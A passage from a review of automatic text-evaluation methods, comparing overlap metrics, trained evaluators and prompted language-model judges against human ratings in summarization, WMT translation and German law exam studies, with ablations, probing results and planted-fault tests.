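Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, looked for such shared cues directly. They computed simple properties of each summary, including its word count and several readability formulas that estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. They then checked which of these correlated with human scores for relevance and coherence, and which with GPT models' scores. When they instructed the models to use the measures that track human scores, the models' ratings moved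 closer to the human ones. But this evidence is also correlational, since a readability formula can track a judge's scores either because the judge favours simple sentences or because the better systems happened to write them.

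## Correlation studies on translation and other tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from news summaries, and much of it from one set of ratings that has been public since 2020. Translation provides a stronger test. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects human ratings of new translations, and research teams submit their evaluators' scores before those ratings are public. The ratings therefore cannot be in any evaluator's training data, and all the evaluators are compared on the same texts.

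BLEU did poorly in these tests for years. In the 2022 test, trained evaluators agreed with expert raters better than BLEU did, so the title of the report included the phrase "Stop Using BLEU". The best-known trained evaluator, COMET, converts the source, candidate and reference into vectors and uses them to predict a score, which it has learned to do from earlier years' ratings. Trained evaluators still did well in 2024, when some of the translations came from large language models.

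### The split result of 2025

The 2025 results were very different. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 evaluators on 16 language pairs. Thirteen pairs go from English into another language, such as Chinese, Italian, Bhojpuri or Maasai. A program selected difficult texts from news, short stories, speech transcripts and social media posts, and about 20 systems translated them for each pair.

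Raters evaluated *segments*, which in 2025 were paragraph-like passages. For 14 language pairs, they marked the errors in a segment and then scored it on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). For the other two pairs, the score was based on the number and severity of the errors.

Lavie and colleagues scored the evaluators in two ways, one of which was soft pairwise accuracy at system level. This measure takes account of how clear the difference between two systems is. For each pair of systems, it computes one p-value from the human scores and another from the evaluator's scores, then gives the evaluator a credit of 1 minus the difference between them. Suppose the human scores clearly rank system A higher, with a p-value of 0.02, and the evaluator's scores rank it only slightly higher, with a p-value of 0.40. The credit is 0.62, whereas a simple count of correctly ordered pairs would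 give full credit. If the evaluator's scores had instead ranked system A slightly lower, with a p-value of 0.60, the credit would still have been 0.42.

The segment-level evaluation compared translations of the same segment. It used Deutsch, Foster and Freitag's measure, the share of pairs that a metric correctly orders or ties, along with their procedure for treating small score differences as ties.

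These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

| Evaluator | Type | Uses reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Embedding metric | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap metric | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embedding metric | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Overlap metric | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
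| TASER, with reference | Prompted (o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER, without reference | Prompted (o3) | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted (GPT-4.1 mini) | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompted | No | 0.527 | 0.274 |

GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems, but even BLEU did better than it at judging single segments. YiSi-1, which works much like BERTScore but gives rare words more weight, was the best on single segments, with chrF and BERTScore close behind. Small language models did badly at both tasks.

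The comparison is not quite even, because the organisers gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and ten other models a fixed prompt without the reference. TASER uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3 both with and without the reference, and adding the reference raised its segment-level score from 0.499 to 0.549, only 0.009 below YiSi-1. A good part of the overlap metrics' lead may therefore come from having the human translation rather than from how they use it.

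Ties probably explain another part. The test included a control program that scores a translation from the source text alone. It gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it is right only when people also tied them. Its result of 0.193 implies that people tied about a fifth of the pairs. An evaluator that gave random scores and never tied would get half of the remaining pairs right and score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored below that, yet it ranked systems better than almost any other evaluator, so it can hardly have been guessing and more likely gave many translations the same round number. The tie procedure can merge close scores but can't separate equal ones. Averaging over many segments does separate them, which would help explain why the same judges did so well at system level.

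### What the organisers checked

Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising and say it needs further analysis. They point to the difficult source texts, the wider range of languages, and the segments, which are longer and therefore fewer. They also tested several explanations. Replacing soft pairwise accuracy with a simple count of correctly ordered system pairs hardly changed the scores, so the choice of measure does not explain why chrF and BLEU did well at system level.

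In a second check, Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems that developers might have tuned to score well on particular evaluators. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 at system level, while chrF, which hardly anyone now tunes a system to, barely moved, and neither did GPT-4.1. Tuning explains only part of COMET-22's weak result, however, because it still scored slightly below chrF's 0.786. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which relied on automatic scores, warns of a similar bias towards systems that use such scores to choose among their own drafts.

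The third check compared language pairs with strong and weak human references. In five pairs, raters placed the reference above every machine translation, but in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German it ranked around the middle. System-level agreement for YiSi-1, chrF, BLEU and BERTScore was about 0.15 to 0.16 lower in the three pairs with weak references than in the other five. For GPT-4.1 it was only 0.03 lower, and for several smaller language models it was 0.14 to 0.20 higher. The target language probably also contributed to these gains, since the weak references are in Russian, Chinese and German, which small models handle much better than Icelandic or Estonian.

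People also rated only half of the inputs. To save effort, the organisers chose those whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF. This left out cases where the candidates were nearly identical and one was better because of a single word. Those cases should be especially hard to judge with overlap metrics, so leaving them out may have made these metrics look more accurate than they are, although the paper doesn't test this.

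Lavie and colleagues also worked out how large a difference in score has to be to be meaningful. A lead of 0.87 BLEU points gave 80% confidence that the difference was statistically significant, but it took a lead of 3.0 points to give 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference. Translation researchers have commonly treated half a BLEU point as an improvement, which is below both thresholds. For GPT-4.1, which scored on a 100-point scale, the thresholds were 1.5 and 6.1 points.

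### WMT26

The split did not continue in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on a family of translation models, reproduces some of the official results, which cover eight language pairs.

| Evaluator | Uses reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | Yes | 0.885 | 0.566 |
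| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | No | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |

The strongest language models now led at both the segment and system levels, with a much larger lead on segments. The results that Tencent reproduces do not include YiSi-1, the segment-level leader of 2025. chrF remained ahead of a judge built on Llama 3.3, an older open model, so replacing an overlap metric with a language model would not always have been an improvement.

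The newer models probably explain much of the improvement, but the organisers also changed the test. The 2026 segment-level figures use Pairwise Difference Pearson, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced. For each pair of translations of the same segment, it takes the difference between the two human scores and the difference between the evaluator's two scores, then computes Pearson's r over all these pairs. If people gave 90 and 60 and the evaluator gave 80 and 70, the pair contributes the point (30, 10). A tie by the evaluator is a difference of zero, which lowers the correlation only slightly when the human scores are close. The 2025 measure counted the same tie as a complete error unless the human scores were also tied. The new measure therefore penalises evaluators less for giving round numbers, which can produce ties.

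The references also changed. Professional translators wrote them from scratch in 2025, but for WMT26 (2026) people corrected machine translations, or a program generated and selected the references. Such a reference may share wording with the system that produced its first draft, which could unfairly raise that system's chrF or BLEU score. According to the WMT26 task description, raters also followed a new procedure, in which they saw three translations side by side. Because so much changed at once, the two years' figures can't be used to measure how much the judges themselves improved.

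People also find it difficult to choose between translations of the same passage. Tencent had ten professional annotators score three translations of each of 217 Chinese or English texts. English translation experts then revised the scores, and the averages of the revised scores were treated as correct. On average, the annotators picked the better translation of a pair 54.7% of the time. Tencent's judge, TransRubric, which prompts language models to list errors before they give a score, did so 59.9% of the time. Since the correct answers came from the annotators' own scores, the comparison should if anything have favoured the annotators.

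### Languages with little data

Overlap metrics need a reference translation, which some language pairs lack. In the 2025 test, neither English–Maasai nor English–Italian had one in time, so BLEU and chrF could not be used on either pair. GEMBA-v2 did best on the two together, with 0.764 at system level and 0.512 at segment level. GPT-4.1 reached 0.725 and 0.496, with the system-level figure well below the 0.849 it reached on the other pairs.

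Some systems in the 2025 test made basic errors, writing Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether the evaluators could identify translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of these failures that an evaluator flagged with the share of flagged translations that were failures.

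| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| BERTScore | 84% | 51% | 50% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Control that reads only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The figures for Arabic are high, but the control scores 76% without using the translation at all. So many of the Arabic translations failed that flagging every one would do about as well. All the evaluators' results are also somewhat inflated, because Lavie and colleagues chose each one's threshold for flagging a translation after seeing the correct answers. chrF's 17% on Serbian is puzzling, since text in Latin letters shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference. On Estonian and Russian, where such failures were rare, the second human rater also did poorly, at 24% and 13%.

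According to Lavie and colleagues, trained evaluators also tend to give lower scores to translations into languages with little data, whatever the translation's quality. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine translation metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found that scores were not comparable across languages. A system's average score over many languages can therefore differ from human judgment, and the paper proposes rescaling each language's scores before averaging.

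Developers also have difficulty checking a judge in a language they can't read. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, entered a prompted judge in WMT26, which included Northern Sámi, a language neither of them speaks. They made a practice set by damaging half of 2,000 segments with punctuation errors, missing words and random insertions. They acknowledge that this set is nowhere near equivalent to real rated data.

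### German law exams

Overlap metrics have also done well on long written answers to German law exams, where one might expect them to fail. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) compared each answer with an expert's model solution using BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and several embedding metrics. They also had GPT-5.4-mini grade each answer on ten criteria, with the expert's solution in the prompt.

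Human reviewers graded 45 of the answers, with three grades per answer, without knowing their origin. People had written 15 alone and 15 with help from AI, and language models had written the other 15. The language-model judge's scores correlated with the average human grade at 0.76 (Pearson), and METEOR's at about 0.72. Nagl and colleagues also report strong correlations for BLEU and ROUGE. With only 45 answers, 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.54 to 0.84 for METEOR and 0.60 to 0.86 for the judge, so the study can't show which agrees better with human graders.

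Nagl and colleagues also had 12 language models answer all 15 exam tasks and reported how well the metrics correlated with the judge's scores on those answers.

| Metric | Correlation with the judge, answer by answer | Correlation with the judge's ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| MoverScore | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| METEOR | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore | 0.48 | 0.83 |
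| Sentence embeddings | 0.28 | – |

Sentence embeddings, which turn a whole text into one vector, did worst. But these figures measure agreement with another automatic evaluator, not with people. Both the judge and the metrics had the model solution, so they might agree because both reward answers that resemble it. Nagl and colleagues checked for this on the 45 graded answers and found the opposite, with the judge giving high-overlap answers less credit than the human graders did.

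They attribute the result to the form of the answers. A German law student has to name the legal rule, define its elements, apply each one to the facts and then state the conclusion. A good answer about a contract of sale will almost certainly cite section 433 of the Civil Code and use the same technical terms as the model solution, and an answer with few of those terms has probably missed the point. The judge's correlation with human grades was also lower on text from language models (0.64) than on answers that people had written or co-written (0.76). If language models can produce the right form without the substance, overlap metrics could also correlate less well with human grades on their text.

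### How closely a good answer must resemble the reference

These results suggest that overlap metrics work well when a good answer has to use much the same words as the reference. This is an inference, since none of the studies varied that condition on its own. METEOR's correlation was 0.72 on law exams but averaged 0.33 on the chatbot replies in Topical-Chat, where two good replies may have nothing in common. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a Pearson coefficient and the second a Spearman. The QAGS results also fit, since ROUGE-2 tracked factual consistency only on the summaries that mostly copied from the article. Translation is in between, because the source fixes what a translation must convey but leaves a good deal of choice in the wording.

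Describing computer code is probably another task where the wording can vary freely. For example, "returns the largest value in the list" and "finds the maximum element" describe the same function but share only the word "the". Yet *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026), a review of research on generating such descriptions, found that most studies relied on overlap metrics, which may not capture whether a description has the right meaning.

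How closely outputs resemble their references may explain when an overlap metric is useful, but it doesn't determine whether a language model will do better. Translations did not become less like their references between 2021 and 2024, yet trained evaluators continued to outperform BLEU. In 2026, the strongest prompted judges outperformed chrF without using a reference. The quality of the evaluator and of the reference also matters.

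A developer can roughly estimate how much a task constrains wording by collecting two or three human answers to each of a few dozen questions and measuring how much their wording overlaps. When two good answers share few words, as with the human summaries in SummEval, a third answer's overlap with either is weak evidence of its quality.

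## Ablations and probes: where the advantage comes from

Language-model evaluators differ from ROUGE and BERTScore in several ways. Most read the source article, judge each quality dimension separately and run on more capable models. Some also write out their reasoning, or use the model's probabilities to produce finer scores than whole numbers. Correlation with human ratings reflects all these differences together, so researchers separate them with ablations, in which they remove or change one part of an evaluator and measure the correlation again. The choice of model and UniEval's training have clear effects in these ablations, while naming the criterion and using finer scores have smaller ones. Reading the article is probably important too, but the ablations of UniEval and G-Eval don't include a version without it.

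### Reading the source

UniEval's inputs differ between dimensions, which allows a rough check on whether its advantage comes from using the source article. For relevance it uses the candidate and a reference, the same texts that ROUGE uses, and its Spearman correlation on SummEval is 0.10 higher than the best ROUGE variant's. For fluency it uses only the candidate, and its correlation is 0.29 higher. Neither score uses the article, so the article cannot explain these differences.

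BARTScore's results suggest that the article matters as well. Zhong and colleagues had BARTScore use the reference for relevance and the article for the other three dimensions, with the same model and formula throughout. It is only 0.03 ahead of ROUGE on relevance, but 0.20 to 0.26 ahead on the other three. This isn't a clean test, because relevance is also the dimension on which ROUGE does best.

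Sadeghi and colleagues provide similar indirect evidence. Among the text features they computed for SummEval, a summary's predictability to a small language model given the article best tracked both human and GPT ratings. Predictability without the article tracked the ratings less well, but they calculated it from simple word frequencies, so the article is not the only difference between the two measures.

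In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested perplexity as an evaluator. Perplexity is low when a model gives a text's words high probabilities. The model received only the task, with no question about quality. On SummEval, perplexity had a Pearson correlation of 0.408 with human ratings, against 0.376 for prompts with a full scoring rubric. On the chatbot replies in Topical-Chat, the prompts did better, with 0.426 against 0.189 for perplexity. The comparison is loose because they had no perplexities for the GPT models. Still, much of a judge's success on SummEval may come from the probability it assigns to each summary, and rather little from applying the stated criteria.

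### UniEval's training

Zhong and colleagues tested two parts of UniEval's training: the intermediate stage of yes/no questions and the addition of dimensions one after another. The results are summary-level Spearman correlations on SummEval.

| Version | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| All four dimensions trained at once | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.443 |
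| No intermediate stage | 0.477 | 0.403 | 0.414 | 0.395 | 0.422 |

Both changes hurt coherence most. On Topical-Chat the average also falls, from 0.577 to 0.535 and 0.513, but the largest loss is on the use of a given fact, and coherence falls only slightly. Even without the intermediate stage, UniEval stays ahead of BARTScore's 0.385 on SummEval, so the damaged summaries and the yes/no format must help on their own.

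The UniEval paper also reports tests that left out one intermediate task at a time, using evaluators trained for a single dimension. Consistency fell from 0.472 to 0.417 without the inference questions, coherence from 0.546 to 0.498 without the opening-sentence task, and fluency from 0.433 to 0.415 without the grammar task. Leaving out the general yes/no questions, which have little to do with summaries, lowered all four dimensions and caused the largest average loss, from 0.479 to 0.456. Each figure appears to come from one training run, and some of the differences are small, but chance is unlikely to explain why the losses fell on the dimensions that most resemble the missing tasks.

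A model trained only on the intermediate stage, without any damaged summaries, could evaluate text to some extent. On machine-written sentences about San Francisco restaurants and hotels, its average correlation was 0.255, compared with 0.282 for the full UniEval, 0.263 for BARTScore and 0.150 for ROUGE-1.

### Separate criteria

Results for the single-dimension evaluators also show how much it matters to train an evaluator for the dimension it will score. Each row below is an evaluator trained for one dimension, and each column is a dimension that Zhong and colleagues used it to score.

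| Trained for | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.546 | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| Consistency | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| Fluency | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Relevance | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.463 |

The evaluators average 0.48 on their own dimension and 0.32 on the others. On relevance, the consistency evaluator does worse than ROUGE-1, which reaches 0.326. But the relevance evaluator is almost as good at judging coherence as the coherence evaluator, probably because the training data for both was made by swapping in sentences from similar summaries.

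Separate criteria can't be the main reason UniEval beats ROUGE. Using its relevance evaluator to score every dimension gives an average of 0.417, twice the 0.205 of the best ROUGE variant. Asking a different question for each dimension raises the average to 0.474.

Murugadoss and colleagues compared three levels of instruction for prompted judges on eight datasets with 34 criteria. The generic prompt asked for a quality score, the next one added the criterion's name, and the full rubric also defined the criterion and described each score. The table gives average Pearson correlations with human ratings.

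| Judge | Generic | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

Naming the criterion adds about 0.04 to 0.05. The rubric adds almost nothing for the GPT models, lowers Phi-3's score and raises the smaller Llama's. The rubric helped most on two collections of stories that people had rated for less common qualities, such as surprise. It raised the average from 0.273 to 0.340 on one and from 0.262 to 0.318 on the other. On SummEval the gain was 0.007, presumably because a model has already learned what "coherent" and "fluent" usually mean.

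Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, put more weight on the criteria, calling them critical to reliability. They tested judges on open-ended instructions to chatbots, where what makes a good answer can vary greatly between requests. Asking for several scores in one response can also blur the criteria. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025), which covers meeting summaries, reports that four scores obtained this way in 2023 were all highly correlated with one another, though a newer GPT model separated them better.

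### Instructions for finding errors

Instructions make a larger difference when the judge has to mark individual errors. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations and used F1 scores to compare language models' markings with theirs. One expert scored 45.5 against the others on the same measure.

With GPT-5.2, a brief prompt scored 34.2. Adding full definitions of the error categories lowered this to 31.2, but definitions with short examples raised it to 39.3. The brief prompt with two complete worked examples scored highest, at 45.7. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Examples helped when several experts had marked them and agreed, but examples based on WMT's ordinary annotations made the score lower than using the same prompt with no examples.

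Most of this gain probably comes from learning what these annotators count as an error. On translations that other annotators marked under different rules, the same two examples added only 0.3 points of F1 for English–German and 2.3 for Chinese–English. They slightly lowered F1 on three other language pairs.

### The model behind the prompt

Liu and colleagues removed the evaluation steps and the probability weighting from G-Eval in turn. Their averages let readers compare the effect of each part with the effect of changing the model.

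| Version of G-Eval | Average Spearman on SummEval |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, complete | 0.514 |
| GPT-4, no evaluation steps | 0.500 |
| GPT-4, no probability weighting | 0.502 |
| GPT-3.5, complete | 0.401 |
| GPT-3.5, no probability weighting | 0.346 |

The steps and the weighting add 0.014 and 0.012 for GPT-4, while the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 adds 0.113. When the averages are recalculated from the four dimensions, the steps and the weighting each add about 0.02, still far less than the change of model. The GPT-4 results may also have a problem, because Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found "something odd" in the prompts and decided not to use the results as a fair comparison.

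In other experiments, too, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Murugadoss and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was 0.156 ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo when both used the full rubric, while switching from the generic prompt to the full rubric improved GPT-4 Turbo by only 0.055. When Popov and colleagues gave twelve models the same prompt and examples, F1 ranged from 24.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 48.7 for GPT-5.4.

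Newer models are not always better judges, as the older GPT-4.1 scored 48.5 on the same test and GPT-5.2 scored 45.9. GPT-5.4 had the best F1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro more often picked the better of two translations, agreeing with the experts on 74.7% of pairs, compared with 67.0% for GPT-5.4. Merging the error reports of three different models raised F1 to 52.1, while merging three runs of one model gave 50.8.

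Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, combined each of ten recent reasoning models with several prompts and rating scales. The models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and checked answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answer. The choice of model was the largest source of variation in both tasks. On average, the judges graded 96.5% of the exam answers correctly, but their leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. The accuracy figure is probably somewhat too high, since the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts were used as the ground truth for 553 of the 600 answers.

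Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 shows that the choice of model matters but not why, because the two differ in size, data and training. Narayanan's comparison of six sizes of Qwen2.5 comes closer to isolating the effect of size.

### Written reasoning

Removing G-Eval's evaluation steps, which are the same for every summary, lowered GPT-4's Spearman correlation with human ratings by 0.052 on fluency and by at most 0.018 on any other dimension. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.523 on SummEval both with and without the steps, and explains that the steps mostly restate the criteria.

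Chiang and Lee tested whether it helps to have ChatGPT reason about the particular summary it is rating. They averaged 20 ratings of each SummEval summary and computed the Pearson correlation between these averages and human ratings.

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with evaluation steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
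| Free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Prompting for an explanation or analysis clearly beat prompting for a score alone, but reasoning can't be the whole cause. When the prompt left the answer format open, ChatGPT still mostly gave a single number, yet the correlations rose on three dimensions. An explanation written after the score also can't influence it. Chiang and Lee suggest that requesting an explanation leads the model to give scores that are easier to explain, and that these tend to be closer to human scores, but they did not test this directly.

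Later studies mostly find little benefit from reasoning. Yamauchi and colleagues report minimal gains once the criteria are clear. In the AutoMin results, scores from a prompt that called for reasoning correlated less with human ratings than scores from the plain prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that lowering the models' reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither accuracy nor leniency, although their judges were given the correct answer. But Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found that explicit reasoning made judges more accurate at deciding whether a response meets a particular requirement. Reasoning may help more with questions that have a checkable answer than with overall impressions such as coherence, but these studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

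### Score format and comparison

Probability weighting raised the correlation by 0.055 for GPT-3.5 but only 0.012 for GPT-4. Measured by Kendall's τ, weighting lowered GPT-4's correlation from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the many ties among unweighted whole-number scores, which τ does not count as mistakes.

Chiang and Lee's results also suggest that variety among the sampled ratings is useful. When they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, the correlations of G-Eval's score-only prompt fell sharply, while those of the prompts with explanations hardly changed. Yamauchi and colleagues likewise found that sampling agreed better with human preferences than always taking the most probable answer.

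The rating scale also has a modest effect. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, ratings on scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 had an average error of 0.44 points after conversion to a seven-point scale, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser scales. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges overrated the toxicity of sentences by 0.31 points on average, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than the middle of the range.

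Side-by-side comparison clearly improved ranking for only one of three models, and it did not improve error marking. When Popov and colleagues put two translations in the same prompt, Gemini 3 Flash picked the one with the better expert error score in 73.3% of pairs, up from 68.0%. GPT-5.4 rose only from 67.0% to 68.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 65.7%. With 300 pairs, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. F1 for marking errors did not improve because the models flagged fewer errors, although a larger share of those were real.

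A judge may get the benefit of comparison without comparing candidates with each other. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, gave a direct-scoring judge synthetic summaries to compare with each candidate. Its average correlation was 0.03 above that of leading pairwise evaluators on SummEval, 0.03 below on Topical-Chat and 0.05 above on a set of stories. Unlike a pairwise judge, it also gives each text a score that a user can compare with a fixed threshold.

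### Inside the judge

The experiments so far consider only the score the model gives. Haldar and colleagues looked at the internal state of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 just before they score a SummEval summary. At each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers, most of which respond to several unrelated things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that converts this list into a much longer one, whose entries are called features. Only a few features are active at a time, so each is more likely to track a single property.

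At a late layer, between 42 and 87 features per criterion were active disproportionately often on either the summaries experts rated high or those they rated low. When Haldar and colleagues shuffled the expert ratings, only two to six features per criterion passed the same test. They then trained a probe on these features and the expert ratings of 1,280 summaries, and tested it on the other 320. The table gives agreement with the median expert rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

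| Criterion | Gemma 3, stated score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, stated score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe agrees better with the experts in seven of the eight cases, all except Gemma 3 on consistency. Both gains on relevance are within the margin of error. A probe on the model's original list of numbers did about as well, scoring 0.679 for coherence in both models, so the autoencoder is not essential to the result.

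Unlike the judge, the probe learned from expert ratings, which gives it an unfair advantage. Haldar and colleagues therefore trained another probe on only the judge's probabilities for the five possible scores. This raised alpha on fluency to 0.380 for Gemma 3 and 0.392 for Qwen 3.5, so most of the disagreement on fluency came from how the judges used the scale. They scored far more harshly than the experts, whose median was 5 for 86% of the summaries. The probes on internal features still reached an alpha about 0.2 higher, which suggests that the models hold some information about quality that their scores don't reflect.

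The features also differ by criterion. When Haldar and colleagues selected features from two separate halves of the training summaries, Gemma 3's feature sets overlapped by an average of 86% for the same criterion and 62% for different ones. For Qwen 3.5, the figures were 83% and 40%. The judges therefore seem to respond to the criterion in the prompt and not just to general quality. But this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that a judge uses these features to score summaries. Automatic descriptions of Gemma 3's features don't show this either, as they mostly concern numbers, computer code and other unrelated topics.

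A larger doubt is about how the summaries were split. The same articles and the same 16 systems appear in both the training and the test set, so a probe could partly be matching a system's style to the ratings experts usually gave it. Haldar and colleagues reply that 13 surface features, such as length, punctuation and repeated word pairs, reached an alpha of only 0.138 at best, and that features selected for one criterion predict it better than a pool selected for all four. Neither argument rules the problem out, because a system's style may go beyond those 13 features, and a probe trained separately for each criterion could learn each system's usual rating on that criterion. Training the probes on some systems and testing them on others would be a better check.

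## Controlled tests: missed errors and biases

An evaluator's scores can track human ratings for the wrong reason, for example because it responds to the style of the better systems. Correlations can't rule this out, but controlled tests can help. A researcher changes only one property of a text and scores both versions. The score should fall if the change introduces a fault, and stay about the same if the change is harmless, such as rewording the text or moving it within the prompt. A good test includes both kinds of change, because an evaluator that lowered its score after every edit would catch every fault without distinguishing faults from harmless changes.

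### Faults planted in news summaries

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, ran UniEval, BERTScore, BARTScore and ROUGE on the same damaged summaries. They damaged the published summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and used ten other human summaries of each article as references. The damage included dropped prepositions, swapped names and negated sentences. They increased each kind of damage in steps, and a metric passed only if its average score kept falling.

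The metrics passed most of the tests, but many failed when the end of the summary was missing. A text that stops in mid-sentence is ungrammatical and has lost information, yet ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BERTScore's F1, several versions of BARTScore and UniEval's average over its four dimensions did not fall steadily as more was cut. BERTScore's recall fell as the summary got shorter, but its precision rose and cancelled the loss. He et al. suspect that summaries of the same article resemble each other most in their opening words, so a cut removes the words least likely to have a match. They advise reporting precision and recall separately or giving recall more weight. ROUGE's F1 probably fails for the same reason. UniEval must have a different problem, since most of its dimensions don't use a reference.

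Other failures also follow from the metrics' formulas. ROUGE-2 hardly fell when sentences swapped places, because moving a whole sentence breaks only the word pairs at its two ends. BARTScore rose when a summary ended by repeating its last four words, because each new repetition is easy for a language model to predict. With 30 repetitions, one version of the metric rose from −2.98 to −2.35.

Two more candidates, a copy of the entire article and a good summary of a different article, show what UniEval's scores leave out.

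| Candidate | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary | 0.897 | 0.859 | 0.919 | 0.781 | 0.864 |
| Copy of the whole article | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.915 | 0.869 | 0.920 |
| Summary of a different article | 0.577 | 0.044 | 0.925 | 0.704 | 0.563 |

The copied article scores higher than the published summary on UniEval. Each of its four scores is defensible, because an article is normally coherent, agrees with itself and contains everything important, but none of UniEval's questions covers brevity. BERTScore's F1 handles this case better, falling from 0.22 to 0.07, because most words in a full article have no close match in a short reference. For the summary of the wrong article, UniEval's consistency score drops almost to zero, as it should, but its relevance score stays at 0.70, even though a summary of another story can't contain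 the important content of this one. People can also exploit such weaknesses deliberately, so a single automatic score is poor protection against anyone with a reason to cheat.

BLEU passed every test that He and colleagues ran on translations, yet it agrees with human raters less well than some metrics that failed. To pass, a metric only has to give obviously damaged text a worse score on average. A metric can therefore pass without penalizing serious errors more than unusual synonyms, a distinction BLEU makes poorly.

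### Faults planted in chatbot answers

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, tested five language models as prompted judges of answers to 500 requests. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers and then introduced 22 kinds of fault, such as changing 1987 to 1887 or leaving out an essential fact. Graduate students checked that each fault deserved a lower mark. The final set had 1,884 faulty answers and 516 with only harmless changes, many of them paraphrases.

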